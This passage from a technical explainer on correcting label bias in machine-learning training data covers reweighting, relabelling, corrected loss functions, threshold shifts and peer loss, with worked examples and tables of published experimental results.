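An analyst who cannot estimate the error rates may still believe something about the true labels as a whole, for example that groups A and B have the same base rate. If that is true, the gap between the recorded rates, 30% and 18%, must come from label bias, and the analyst can adjust the training until the gap disappears.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) turned this idea into a method. The method leaves every label unchanged and gives each training example a weight that sets how much it counts in the loss. The analyst supplies a fairness criterion and each person's group, but not α or β.

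### The closest labels with a given bias

Jiang and Nachum assume that the true chances satisfy the fairness criterion, and that the recorded chances are as close to the true ones as they can be while violating it by some amount. They have in mind a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased, perhaps unconsciously, or a written exam that favours some groups although its designers meant it to be fair.

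They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a person with true chance p and recorded chance r, it is

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is 0 when r equals p and grows as they move apart. If p is 0.7, the divergence is 0.02 for a recorded chance of 0.6 and 0.17 for a recorded chance of 0.42.

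In the running example, B's recorded rate of 18% is 6 points below the 24% rate for both groups together. Many sets of recorded chances would produce that gap. The assumption is that the actual set is the one with the smallest average divergence from the true chances.

Finding this set is a standard problem of minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. The usual solution adds the fixed quantity to the first with a multiplier, λ. For each person, we then minimise the divergence plus λcr, where c is the effect of that person's recorded chance on the gap. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

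ln(r/(1 − r)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − λc.

The ratio r/(1 − r) is the *odds* of a positive label. A chance of 0.75, for example, means odds of 3. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

r/(1 − r) = e^(−λc) × p/(1 − p).

For demographic parity, c is the same for everyone in a group, so the bias multiplies every member's odds by the same number. An analyst can undo it by multiplying the recorded odds by w = e^(λc).

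### Why weights can replace the true labels

Jiang and Nachum do this multiplication with weights. A person recorded as positive gets the weight w/(1 + w), and a person recorded as negative gets 1/(1 + w).

Suppose w is 2 and 100 people share a recorded chance of 25%. Their recorded odds are 1/3, so their true odds are 2/3 and their true chance is 40%. The 25 recorded positives have a weight of 2/3 each, or 16.7 in total. The 75 recorded negatives have a weight of 1/3 each, or 25 in total. Positives make up 16.7/41.7, or 40%, of the total weight, so a model trained on the weighted examples learns the true chance.

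The weights also change how much these people count as a group. The 100 people have a total weight of 41.7, whereas 100 people with a recorded chance of 80% would have 60. Jiang and Nachum's central theorem combines both effects. For any loss, training on the recorded labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels in a population where some kinds of people are more common than in the real one.

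The proof takes one step. For each x, the weight times the recorded probability of a label equals the true probability of that label times a factor φ(x), which does not depend on the label:

φ(x) = (w r(x) + 1 − r(x)) / (1 + w).

Averaging the weighted loss over everyone therefore gives the loss on the true labels, with people of type x counted φ(x) times.

The shift in the population does little harm to a flexible model with ample data, because the best prediction for each x is the same whatever weight x gets. It may change the predictions of a simple model that has to compromise between different people. Jiang and Nachum prove that, if the correct λ is known, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the true probabilities as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. With ten features, halving the bound on the average squared error takes about 17 million times as much data.

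### The algorithm

In practice λ is unknown, so the algorithm searches for a value that makes the trained model fair. For demographic parity, the steps are:

1. Train an ordinary model, with every weight equal to 1. Set λ to 0 for each group on a list that the analyst chooses.
2. For each listed group, take the model's average prediction for the group and subtract its average prediction for everyone.
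3. Subtract the result from the group's λ. A group with too few positive predictions therefore gets a higher λ.
4. For each person, add up the λs of the listed groups they belong to, and let w be e to the power of the total. Use w to calculate the person's weight, as above.
5. Retrain the model with the new weights and return to step 2. Jiang and Nachum used 100 loops in their experiments.

Suppose the features in the running example carry no information except the group, so the model gives everyone in B the same prediction. The table shows what happens if the analyst lists only B.

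| Loop | λ | Weight of B's recorded positives | Weight of B's recorded negatives | Average prediction in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18.0% |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.529 | 0.471 | 19.8% |
| 100 | 0.669 | 0.661 | 0.339 | 30.0% |

The final prediction is correct only because the analyst listed the right group. If the analyst had listed only A, the algorithm would have lowered A's rate to 18%. With both groups listed, the rates would have met at about 23.5%. Demographic parity requires equal rates but does not determine what they should be, so the analyst also needs to know which group's records to trust. The derivation spreads the bias over both groups: c is positive for B and negative for A, so the closest labels with a given gap lower B's odds and raise A's.

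Equal opportunity and equalized odds pose a further difficulty because both refer to the true labels. Jiang and Nachum use the recorded labels instead. For equal opportunity, the algorithm compares average predictions among recorded positives. This is reasonable if B's misses are random, but not if they cluster among people who seldom see a doctor. For equalized odds, the algorithm uses separate λs for recorded positives and recorded negatives. Here even random misses distort B's recorded false positive rate, and *Recovering from Biased Data* shows that equalized odds on the recorded labels can then rule out the best classifier.

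### What the experiments can show

Jiang and Nachum tested the method with logistic regression on five public datasets. They compared it with ordinary training, with separate cut-offs for each group, and with a training loss that penalizes unfairness. Each cell of the table gives the error rate and then the violation of demographic parity, both on test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Separate cut-offs | Penalty | Reweighting |
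|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14.15%, 0.1173 | 16.60%, 0.0129 | 20.47%, 0.0198 | 16.51%, 0.0037 |
| Bank (marketing) | 9.41%, 0.0349 | 9.70%, 0.0068 | 10.46%, 0.0126 | 9.63%, 0.0056 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 31.49%, 0.2045 | 32.53%, 0.0201 | 40.16%, 0.0495 | 35.44%, 0.0155 |
| Crime (local crime rates) | 11.62%, 0.4211 | 32.06%, 0.0653 | 28.46%, 0.0519 | 30.06%, 0.0107 |
| German (credit) | 24.85%, 0.0766 | 24.85%, 0.0346 | 25.45%, 0.0410 | 25.15%, 0.0137 |

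Reweighting had the smallest violation on all five datasets. Across all the fairness criteria tested, it had the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. One exception was equal opportunity on the crime data, where separate cut-offs gave a smaller violation (0.0584 against 0.0833) and a much lower error rate (17.64% against 26.85%).

The results show that the algorithm achieves the intended equality and that it largely holds for new people. They cannot show that the predictions are closer to the truth, because the error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels. On Adult, the error rose from 14.15% to 16.51%, which could reflect more disagreement with biased labels or with correct ones. Adult is also an odd test of label bias, since its labels record whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and men and women do differ in pay.

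In a second experiment, the true labels were known. Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". This raised the share of 2s among the training labels from 10% to about 28%. They then ran the algorithm, requiring the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

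| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Altered labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Altered labels, predictions adjusted afterwards | 89.79% |
| Altered labels, penalty in the loss | 94.05% |
| Altered labels, reweighting | 96.16% |

The version published in 2020 gives 97.00% for reweighting and the same figures for the rest. The correction clearly works here, but the researchers supplied the true rate of 10%, which an analyst with biased labels usually lacks. The test also involves no groups of people, and it is easier than most disputed cases because nearly every image shows one digit clearly. The researchers left 80% of the labels unchanged, so the correct digit remained the most common label for every kind of image. The uncorrected network probably lost accuracy by partly memorising the wrong labels, whereas under-recording in group B changes what even a perfect learner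 would predict.

### Multiplying odds does not undo under-recording

Jiang and Nachum's weights multiply odds, but random under-recording multiplies probabilities. If the records capture 60% of B's positives, everyone's recorded chance is 0.6 times their true chance. The number by which we must multiply the recorded odds to restore the true odds is then

(1 − 0.6p) / (0.6(1 − p)),

which depends on p.

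| True chance | True odds | Recorded chance | Recorded odds | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 1.7 |

A single weight can correct group B's average prediction and still leave the individual predictions wrong. Suppose B has 250 people with a true chance of 0.9 and 750 with a true chance of 0.1, which gives the usual 300 positives. The algorithm raises B's average prediction to 30% with a multiplier of about 2.7. It then predicts 0.76 for the people at 0.9 and 0.15 for the people at 0.1. The average is right, but the method has assigned some of the missing positives to the wrong people. A programme that accepted everyone with a predicted chance above 80% would accept high-risk people in A but reject people with the same true risk in B.

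The two forms of bias describe different behaviour. A labeller who halves the odds for B is harsh in doubtful cases but accepts clear ones. A true chance of 50% becomes 33%, while 98% only falls to 96%. Records that randomly lose 40% of positives are as likely to lose a clear case as a doubtful one, so 98% falls to 59%.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that the odds form arises from *selection bias*, in which people are missing from the data. If 40% of B's positives were missing rather than recorded as negative, 100 people with a true chance of 0.9 would leave 54 positives and 10 negatives, giving odds of 5.4 instead of the true 9. That multiplies the odds by 0.6. The odds for people with a true chance of 0.1 would also be multiplied by 0.6, so a single weight would correct both. For group-dependent error, they derive the straight line described earlier.

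*Recovering from Biased Data* is more favourable to reweighting. It proves that, under certain conditions, a single weight on B's positives recovers the best classifier even when the labels are wrong. In its model, however, everyone has one of two true chances, one above 50% and one below, so the weight can work without restoring those chances. It only has to put each kind of person on the correct side of 50%, as with 0.76 and 0.15 in the example.

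An analyst who accepts equal base rates can use a corrected loss instead. If A's records are complete and B's misses are random, equal base rates imply that β in B is 1 − 0.18/0.30 = 0.4, and the analyst can put this value into the loss. The data may also contradict the assumption. If β is 0.4, nobody in B should have more than a 60% chance of being recorded as positive. Favier and colleagues derive such conditions for several combinations of bias and fairness assumption, so that analysts can check their assumptions against the data.

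### The dispute over equal base rates

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave the assumption of equal base rates its usual name, "we're all equal". They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's ability, from the measurements available, such as test scores. Under "we're all equal", the groups hardly differ in the underlying qualities, so any large difference in the measurements comes from the measuring. The opposing view is "what you see is what you get", under which the measurements are accurate. (Favier and colleagues use "we're all equal" for a different assumption, that people with the same features have the same true chance whatever their group. PURPLE relies on that one, and it allows base rates to differ.)

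The assumption can be read as a factual claim or a moral one. On the factual reading, the groups are alike, and there is independent evidence of faulty measurement. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African-American students. On the moral reading, the groups may differ by the time of the decision, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools, and the decision should treat them as equal. The mathematics is the same for both, but on the moral reading the recorded labels may be accurate, and the "true" labels are what the labels would be in a fairer world.

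The case for demographic parity is strong if the assumption holds. Friedler and colleagues prove that treating the groups alike then avoids discrimination, however badly the measurements distort the underlying qualities. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, add that a perfect model would satisfy demographic parity, so requiring parity does not rule out such a model.

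If base rates differ, it does exclude the right answer. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the accuracy of a model satisfying demographic parity, averaged over the two groups, is then at most one minus half the gap in base rates. If B's records were correct, its base rate would be 18%, the gap would be 12 points and the limit would be 94%. Friedler and colleagues also acknowledge that equal treatment of unequal groups discriminates against the group that does better, since its members receive worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. Acting to remove a gap between groups can also be illegal in the United States. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores.

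Yeom and Tschantz propose a compromise in which the analyst chooses what fraction of the recorded gap is real. In the running example, if the fraction is one half, a model may select the two groups at rates up to 6 points apart. Too low a fraction limits accuracy, and too high a fraction allows the model to exaggerate the real difference. The compromise is more realistic than either extreme, but the analyst cannot determine the fraction from the recorded labels.

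The compromise also assumes that the real gap is no larger than the recorded one, which is not always true. In the American audit, costs understated the difference in illness between Black and White patients, so correcting the bias meant giving Black patients more of the extra help. Demographic parity would have cut their share of that help from 17.7% to about 12%, the percentage of all patients who were Black.

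*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to measure the harm from reweighting when the labels are accurate and base rates differ. It studied an older scheme by Kamiran and Calders, which needs no loop. Each example's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would have if group and label were independent, divided by its actual share. In the running example, B's recorded positives would get a weight of 0.12/0.09 = 1.33 and A's would get 0.12/0.15 = 0.8, giving both groups a weighted positive rate of 24%.

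Ionescu and colleagues applied these weights to 3,000 simulated datasets. The harm was greatest when a group made up 20% of the population and had a true rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of cases the model missed in this group by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the harm.

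The same weights could help if the smaller group's cases were under-recorded. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which women from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened or treated. If their true rate is higher and the records are accurate, reweighting makes the model miss more cases. If the records miss enough cases to make the rate look lower than it is, reweighting may partly correct the error. Researchers still disagree about whether the true rates differ.

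### Changing the labels instead of the weights

An analyst who believes that B has 120 missed positives could instead relabel 120 of its recorded negatives as positives. Jiang and Nachum argue that reweighting is legally safer. In 2019 they wrote that altering labels "may be legally prohibited", because a court could see it as training on falsified data. The published version says only that it may have legal implications. Both versions cite a law review article by Barocas and Selbst but no case in which a court treated the two approaches differently. Reweighting may also raise legal questions of its own, because the weights depend on group membership. The practical difference between the approaches can be small. In the example with uninformative features, reweighting produces the same prediction as relabelling 120 people, which is 30% for everyone in B.

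#### Inferring a hidden fair label

Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, treat the true label as a hidden variable that is independent of the group, which assumes equal base rates. The recorded label and the features each depend on both the true label and the group. They fit this model to the data, use each person's features, group and recorded label to calculate the probability that the true label is positive, and replace the recorded label with the more probable one. Unlike a single weight per group, this method can use the features to identify which recorded negatives are likely to be wrong.

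They compared several methods, including Jiang and Nachum's, on synthetic data with known true labels. The fairness gap in the table is the violation of equalized odds, also measured against the true labels.

| Training | Accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 60.6% | 0.51 |
| Recorded labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 60.2% | 0.06 |
| Recorded labels, fairness constraint | 66.2% | 0.14 |
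| Inferred labels | 72.0% | 0.23 |
| Inferred labels, fairness constraint | 70.9% | 0.06 |
| True labels | 72.1% | 0.21 |

Jiang and Nachum's weights nearly eliminated the gap but did not improve accuracy. The model trained on the true labels had a gap of 0.21, so a small gap is no evidence that a method has recovered the true labels. However, the comparison favours label inference because the synthetic data come from the earlier paper that introduced the hidden-label model.

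On real data, the inferred labels matched 98% of the recorded labels in COMPAS and 97% in Adult. Anchlia and Choi take this as a reason for confidence in the inferred labels, but the recorded labels may be biased, so matching them is weak evidence of accuracy.

#### Applying one group's rule to the other

In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham assume that decision-makers treated the majority correctly and were too harsh on the minority. They train a model on the majority alone and apply it to the minority. Where the model predicts a positive and the recorded label is negative, they change the label to positive. An optional second step uses a model trained on the minority to remove undeserved positive labels from the majority.

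In tests on synthetic data with 20% of labels biased, the method corrected 86.7% of the biased labels, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups, but it also made more mistaken changes. In COMPAS, the correction moved the ratio of the minority's positive rate to the majority's from 0.62 to 1.16, past equality.

Uncertain outcomes can cause this kind of overshoot. Suppose both groups resemble the version of group A with less informative features, in which every label is correct and 400 people have a 60% true chance of being positive. A model trained on A would predict a positive for all 400 such people in B. It would therefore change the labels of the 160 who are truly negative, raising B's positive rate from 30% to 46%. Sengamedu and Pham suggest adjusting the model's threshold until the two groups' rates are about equal, but this again assumes equal base rates.

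#### Using similar people to choose which labels to change

*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) connects each person to the ten people with the most similar features. It then strengthens the links within close-knit clusters and weakens the links between clusters. It scores each label by how much it disagrees with the labels of similar people (60% of the score), how uncertain a trained model is about the person (20%), and how much changing the label would bring the groups' rates together (20%).

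The score determines which labels change, and a fairness target determines how many. Sulaiman and Roy require each group's positive rate to be within 5% of the overall rate. In the running example, the overall recorded rate is 24%, so the permitted range is 22.8% to 25.2%. The method would change 48 of B's negatives to positive and 48 of A's positives to negative. Even if all 48 changes in B corrected errors, the 48 changes in A would make correct labels wrong, so the total would remain 120 errors.

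Sulaiman and Roy tested the method on a million applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with applicants aged 50 and over as one group and younger applicants as the other. After training on the corrected labels, they measured the AUC on clean test data. It was 0.874 when they had altered 5% of the older group's labels and 0.799 when they had altered 20%. An earlier relabelling method, Fair-OBNC, scored 0.813 and 0.752, although these figures are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings. The researchers had shuffled the age column at random before adding any errors, so the two groups had equal base rates by construction. Because fraud is so rare, almost all the errors they added were honest applications labelled as fraud, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles fraud labelled as honest.

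## Putting estimated error rates into the training loss

An analyst who has estimates of α and β for each group can put them directly into the training loss, without assuming that the groups have equal base rates. The average of this *corrected loss* over the recorded labels equals the ordinary loss over the true labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) derived it for a single population in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, and Wang and colleagues use it with separate error rates for each group.

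### Deriving the corrected loss

Suppose a model gives a person a probability q of being positive. The ordinary loss for this prediction is L₁ if the person is truly positive and L₀ if they are truly negative. With the commonly used log loss, L₁ is −ln q and L₀ is −ln(1 − q). The analyst doesn't know which of the two applies, so they need replacement losses that equal the true-label loss on average, C₁ for people recorded as positive and C₀ for people recorded as negative.

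A true positive has a chance of 1 − β of a positive record and β of a negative one. A true negative has a chance of α of a positive record and 1 − α of a negative one. The averages are therefore right if

(1 − β) C₁ + β C₀ = L₁

α C₁ + (1 − α) C₀ = L₀.

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − α and the lower one by β, then subtracting, removes C₀ and gives C₁. The same approach gives C₀:

C₁ = ((1 − α) L₁ − β L₀) / (1 − α − β)

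C₀ = ((1 − β) L₀ − α L₁) / (1 − α − β).

We can check that this loss is unbiased by substituting both values into the upper equation. For a true positive, the L₀ coefficients are −(1 − β)β and +β(1 − β), which cancel. The L₁ coefficients add up to (1 − β)(1 − α) − αβ = 1 − α − β, so dividing by 1 − α − β leaves L₁. A true negative gives L₀ in the same way. Since the average is right for each true label, it is right for any mixture of people and any model. The proof requires group-dependent error.

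In group B, where β is 0.4 and α is 0, the formulas become C₁ = 1.67 L₁ − 0.67 L₀ and C₀ = L₀. Each recorded positive enters the loss as a positive with weight 1.67 and as a negative with weight −0.67. The loss for recorded negatives is unchanged.

| Group B | People | Counted as positive | Counted as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive | 180 | 300 | −120 |
| Recorded negative | 820 | 0 | 820 |
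| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The totals match the true numbers, although the method never identifies the 120 missed positives. They also match, on average, among people with the same features, which Jiang and Nachum's single weight per group cannot achieve. Of 100 people in B with a true chance of 70%, the records would show 42 as positive and 58 as negative. The method counts the 42 as 70 positives and −28 negatives, and adding the 58 recorded negatives leaves 30 negatives.

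### The cost of negative weights

A negative weight lowers the loss when the model is wrong about a label. If the model gives a recorded positive in B a 70% chance of being positive, the corrected log loss is −0.21. At 99% it is −3.05, and it falls without limit as the prediction approaches 100%. Recorded negatives with similar features normally keep the prediction from going that high, since their loss rises with it. But a model flexible enough to memorise individual people can push every recorded positive towards 100% and every recorded negative towards 0%, which reproduces the biased labels that the correction was meant to fix.

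The correction is safer with simple models. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss remains convex for the log loss and the squared loss, so training a linear model cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For the log loss, L₀ − L₁ equals t, the logarithm of the predicted odds, so the loss for a recorded positive in B is L₁ − 0.67t. The correction therefore adds a straight line to the ordinary loss, which does not change its curvature. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, L₀ − L₁ is not a straight line, and the corrected loss is not convex in general.

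Dividing by 1 − α − β also magnifies chance variation in the labels. The table shows the weights for several pairs of error rates. The last column gives the number of people needed to estimate a base rate of 30% as precisely as 1,000 true labels would.

| α | β | 1 − α − β | Recorded positive counts as | Recorded negative counts as | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 positive | 1 negative | 1,000 |
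| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.67 positives, −0.67 negatives | 1 negative | 1,950 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 positives, −0.8 negatives | 1.2 negatives, −0.2 positives | 3,600 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 positives, −4 negatives | 1 negative | 6,700 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 positives, −6 negatives | 4 negatives, −3 positives | 105,000 |

Group B would need about twice as many people as group A for equally precise results, even if its error rates were known exactly. Natarajan and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best one available. The part of the limit that depends on the model's flexibility grows by a factor of (1 + |β − α|)/(1 − α − β), which is 2.3 for B.

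The method fails completely when α + β reaches 1. Everyone then has the same chance, α, of being recorded as positive, whatever their true chance of being positive, as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes. The labels contain no information about who is truly positive, so no other method could use them either.

### Keeping the training stable

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the corrected loss to neural networks and any number of classes. The error rates form a matrix with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. The corrected loss requires inverting this matrix, which can be unstable if the rows are nearly alike.

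One of their remedies is to mix the matrix with the identity matrix, which represents perfect labels, before inverting it. This makes the weights smaller but corrects only part of the bias. An equal mixture would reduce β in B from 0.4 to 0.2. Each recorded positive would then count 1.25 times as a positive and −0.25 times as a negative, so the 180 recorded positives would count as 225 instead of 300.

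Their other method, the forward correction, needs no inverse. It leaves the labels alone and changes the model's predictions during training:

1. The model predicts a true chance q for each person.
2. The known error rates convert q into the recorded chance that it implies, α + (1 − α − β)q.
3. The ordinary loss compares this recorded chance with the recorded label.
4. After training, the analyst leaves out the conversion and uses q.

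If the model predicts a 70% chance that someone in B has a positive true label, the conversion gives a 42% chance of a positive record. The log loss is then 0.87 if the record is positive and 0.54 if it is negative. Log loss can't fall below zero, so training can't keep lowering it without limit.

The forward correction guarantees only that the best possible model is the same as with true labels, and the model in use must be flexible enough to come close to it. The corrected loss has a stronger guarantee, since it equals the true loss on average for every model. The forward correction still did better in Patrini and colleagues' image and text experiments. The corrected loss can take negative values, and being right on average is of limited use when training can lower the loss by driving those values down further.

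Some implementations also don't require the error rates in advance. Natarajan and colleagues choose the values of α and β that give the best accuracy in cross-validation, using the recorded labels for both training and testing. This is risky when errors are more common in one direction, as in B, because the model that best matches the recorded labels also predicts their errors. With ample data, cross-validation would select a β of 0 over the correct 0.4 whenever the two lead to different decisions.

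### Correcting the predictions or the threshold after training

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary model on the recorded labels and correct its output. Rearranging the line that links true and recorded chances gives

p(x) = (r(x) − α) / (1 − α − β).

In group B this means dividing each prediction by 0.6. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* shows that the formula also holds when the error rates vary with a person's features, if the analyst knows the rates for those features. Estimation errors can produce impossible values. For example, a prediction of 63% in B would become 105%, so the analyst has to cap the results at 0 and 100%.

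If only the decision matters, moving the threshold is enough. Someone whose true chance is exactly 50% has a recorded chance of α + (1 − α − β)/2, which simplifies to

(1 + α − β) / 2.

In group B, a 50% threshold on the true chance of a positive label becomes 30% on the recorded chance. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives the shift for other thresholds too. A threshold of t on the true chance becomes α + (1 − α − β)t on the recorded chance, where α is the share of true negatives recorded as positive and β is the share of true positives recorded as negative. When error rates differ by group, each group's threshold uses its own α and β.

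| α | β | Recorded chance at a true chance of 50% | Recorded chance at a true chance of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 30% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | 78% |

Equal error rates don't move the 50% threshold because the errors cancel out there. Among 100 people with a true chance of 50%, 50β true positives are recorded as negative and 50α true negatives are recorded as positive. If α and β are equal, 50 people are still recorded as positive. Natarajan and colleagues show this with an ordinary support vector machine on a standard two-dimensional dataset. Without any correction, its accuracy against true labels was 90.8% with no label errors, 90.6% after they flipped 20% of the labels in each class, and 88.5% after they flipped 40%.

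The balance exists only at 50%, as the 80% column shows, and it does not make rankings across groups reliable. Suppose group A's labels are perfect and group B's have α and β of 0.2. A person in B with a true chance of 90% has a recorded chance of 74%, while a person in A with a true chance of 80% has a recorded chance of 80%. A programme filling its places from the top of the list would choose the person in A first.

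#### Positive weights that give the same decisions

The shifted threshold also leads to a loss without negative weights. Natarajan and colleagues give each recorded positive a weight of 1 − c and each recorded negative a weight of c, where c = (1 + α − β)/2. In B, these weights are 0.7 and 0.3. They prove that, on average, the weighted number of mistakes against the recorded labels is a fixed multiple of the number of mistakes against the true labels, plus a constant, so minimising the first also minimises the second.

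Among 100 people in B with a true chance of 50%, the 30 recorded positives have a total weight of 21, and so do the 70 recorded negatives. The model therefore predicts 50%, which is correct. When the true chance is not 50%, the decisions are still right but the predicted probabilities are wrong. For example, people with a true chance of 90% would get a prediction of about 73%. These weights have the same form as Jiang and Nachum's, but the analyst calculates them from error rates instead of searching for a value that equalises the groups.

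#### Measures that need no correction

The error rates are unnecessary for some purposes. Menon and colleagues prove that the model with the best AUC on the recorded labels also has the best AUC on the true ones. The same is true of the balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Both measures are closer to 0.5 on the recorded labels than on the true ones. In group B, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would have an AUC of about 0.76 on the recorded labels.

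An analyst who only needs to rank people within B could therefore train on the recorded labels without correcting them. This does not work for ranking A and B together, because the linear relationship between true and recorded probabilities differs between the two groups.

#### When correction after training is not enough

Correction after training works for a flexible model that estimates r(x) well in each group, since the formula then recovers p(x). Wang and colleagues' claim that it cannot repair a model trained on the uncorrected loss is therefore too strong, but it is a fair warning about simple models, which may fit r(x) badly in ways that no single conversion can undo.

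The corrected loss uses group membership only during training, so a single model can then be used for everyone without group data. Correcting an output or moving a threshold requires knowing a person's group when the decision is made, and some organisations may not want to use that information, or the law may forbid it.

### Peer loss

Peer loss needs less information about the errors. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, took the idea from peer prediction, which rewards people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth, by comparing each report with other people's. The loss for person i is

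ℓ(prediction for i, recorded label of i) − ℓ(prediction for j, recorded label of k),

where j and k are two other people chosen at random. The term on the left rewards agreement with the recorded labels. The term on the right, the peer term, penalises agreement that would occur even between unrelated people, such as when the model predicts "negative" for nearly everyone and most records are negative.

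To see what happens to the label errors, consider the average loss over recorded labels. For a true positive it is (1 − β)L₁ + βL₀, which we can rewrite as

(1 − α − β) L₁ + (α L₁ + β L₀).

For a true negative, the expected loss is (1 − α − β)L₀ plus the same bracketed term. That term depends on the prediction but not on the true label, so it has the same average in the peer term, where predictions and labels come from different people. Subtracting the peer term therefore cancels it, leaving 1 − α − β times the peer loss on true labels.

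In a single population, that multiplier does not affect which model has the lowest loss, so the analyst does not need α or β. With several groups it does matter, because mistakes would count fully in A but only 0.6 times as much in B, and a shared model would favour A. The group-weighted peer loss of Wang and colleagues makes the groups count equally again by dividing each person's loss by 1 − α − β for their group, which requires only the sum α + β for each group.

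#### When the peer loss is exact

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is exact up to a constant if the loss counts mistakes and exactly half of each group is truly positive. The peer term on true labels is then always 1/2, because any prediction is wrong for half of the randomly chosen labels.

With other base rates, the peer loss minimises the sum of the false positive and false negative rates instead of the number of mistakes. A model trained this way marks people as positive when their true chance of being positive exceeds the base rate. In the running example, it would select everyone above 30% instead of 50%. Liu and Guo prove that the model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the difference between the shares of people who are truly positive and truly negative. That difference is 40 percentage points here, so the guarantee is of little use.

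Multiplying the peer term by a suitable weight restores exactness. With π for the base rate and ρ for the recorded rate, the weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − α − β)(2π − 1)/(2ρ − 1).

For B this is 1 − 0.6 × (−0.4)/(−0.64) = 0.625. For A it is 0, which gives the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues use one weight for all groups and tune it on held-out data, but in this example no single weight is exact for both A and B.

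The saving in information is also smaller than it seems. The recorded rate equals α + (1 − α − β)π, so anyone who knows α + β and the base rate π can calculate α, and then β. In B, α is 0.18 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0. Assuming that half of each group is truly positive means assuming a base rate of 0.5. An analyst who knows enough to make the peer loss exact therefore also knows enough to use the corrected loss.

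Liu and Guo suggest balancing the data so the classes are equal in size. But an analyst can only balance the recorded classes. If half the total weight went to B's 180 recorded positives and half to its 820 recorded negatives, true positives would have about 57% of the weight, because some recorded negatives are missed positives.

The better argument for peer loss is that it may train more reliably. Liu and Guo compared it with the corrected loss by training small neural networks on benchmark datasets. They flipped 40% of the positive training labels and 20% of the negative ones, and gave the true error rates to the corrected loss but not to peer loss. For the unbalanced data, they chose the peer weight using held-out data with recorded labels. The table shows accuracy on true labels, averaged over eight runs.

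| Dataset | Balanced: peer loss | Corrected loss | No correction | Unbalanced: peer loss | Corrected loss | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 90.1% | 83.2% | 71.4% | 91.2% | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| Diabetes | 75.5% | 68.1% | 59.6% | 73.9% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| German | 66.4% | 59.0% | 57.2% | 67.6% | 68.1% | 53.5% |
| Waveform | 88.1% | 89.0% | 81.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 83.7% |
| Image | 83.6% | 86.2% | 83.2% | 67.2% | 75.5% | 59.9% |

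Both methods did better than no correction in every row. Peer loss beat the corrected loss on three of the five balanced datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, but on only two of the unbalanced ones. Its successes are surprising because the corrected loss used the true error rates. The datasets have at most a few thousand cases, so the extra variance from negative weights may explain part of the difference. The tests had no separate groups, so they don't show whether peer loss treats groups more equally.

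### When a decision changes the outcome and its recording

All these methods assume the error rates do not depend on what an organisation does for a person. But a care programme may both prevent an illness and change the chance that doctors record one. Guerdan and colleagues describe a patient who, if not enrolled in such a programme, has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. If the same patient is enrolled, the programme prevents the heart attack, but a doctor diagnoses one by mistake.

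Each person therefore has one possible true outcome and one possible record with the programme, and another of each without it. The data contain only the record for the decision actually made. The analyst wants to know a person's true risk under a particular decision, such as the risk of a heart attack without the programme, and needs separate error rates for the two decisions, α₀ and β₀ without the programme and α₁ and β₁ with it.

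#### The health-cost data again

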